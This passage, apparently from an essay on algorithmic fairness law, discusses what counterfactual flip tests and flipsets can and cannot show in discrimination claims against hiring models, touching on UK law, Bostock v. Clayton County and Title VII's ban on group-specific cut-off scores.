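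A counterpart is weak evidence for an individual claimant, because the other side's expert could choose another exact map under which she does not flip. Under the UK rule, she would do better to show that the model would have accepted her if it had not used the disputed criterion. This requires a query about her own record but does not require a counterpart. The range for the share of rejected women who would have been accepted as men could support her case, but it describes the group.

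A flip test cannot establish or refute an employer's justification. For example, it takes a validation study to show whether experience predicts performance in a particular job. An auditor who holds experience fixed as a resolving variable has in effect accepted the employer's justification before testing it, so a claimant's expert should also run the test without holding it fixed. If the dispute is over a less discriminatory alternative, the auditor can run the employer's model and the alternative on the same people and compare acceptance rates and accuracy. The two flipsets can then show who would gain or lose from the change.

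A flip is also poor evidence of disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test for whether sex caused a decision as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes, but a transport map changes many things at once. If sex is an input to the model, the auditor should submit the same record twice, changing only sex. If it isn't, the claimant needs evidence that the employer chose the features because of their link to sex, and a flipset cannot show intent.

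An audit can also find no flips when an employer has broken the law. In the earlier example with normal scores, a pass mark of 50 for group 0 and 60 for group 1 produced no flips under the quantile map. Section 703(l) of Title VII prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who adopted those pass marks to avoid flips would break that rule.
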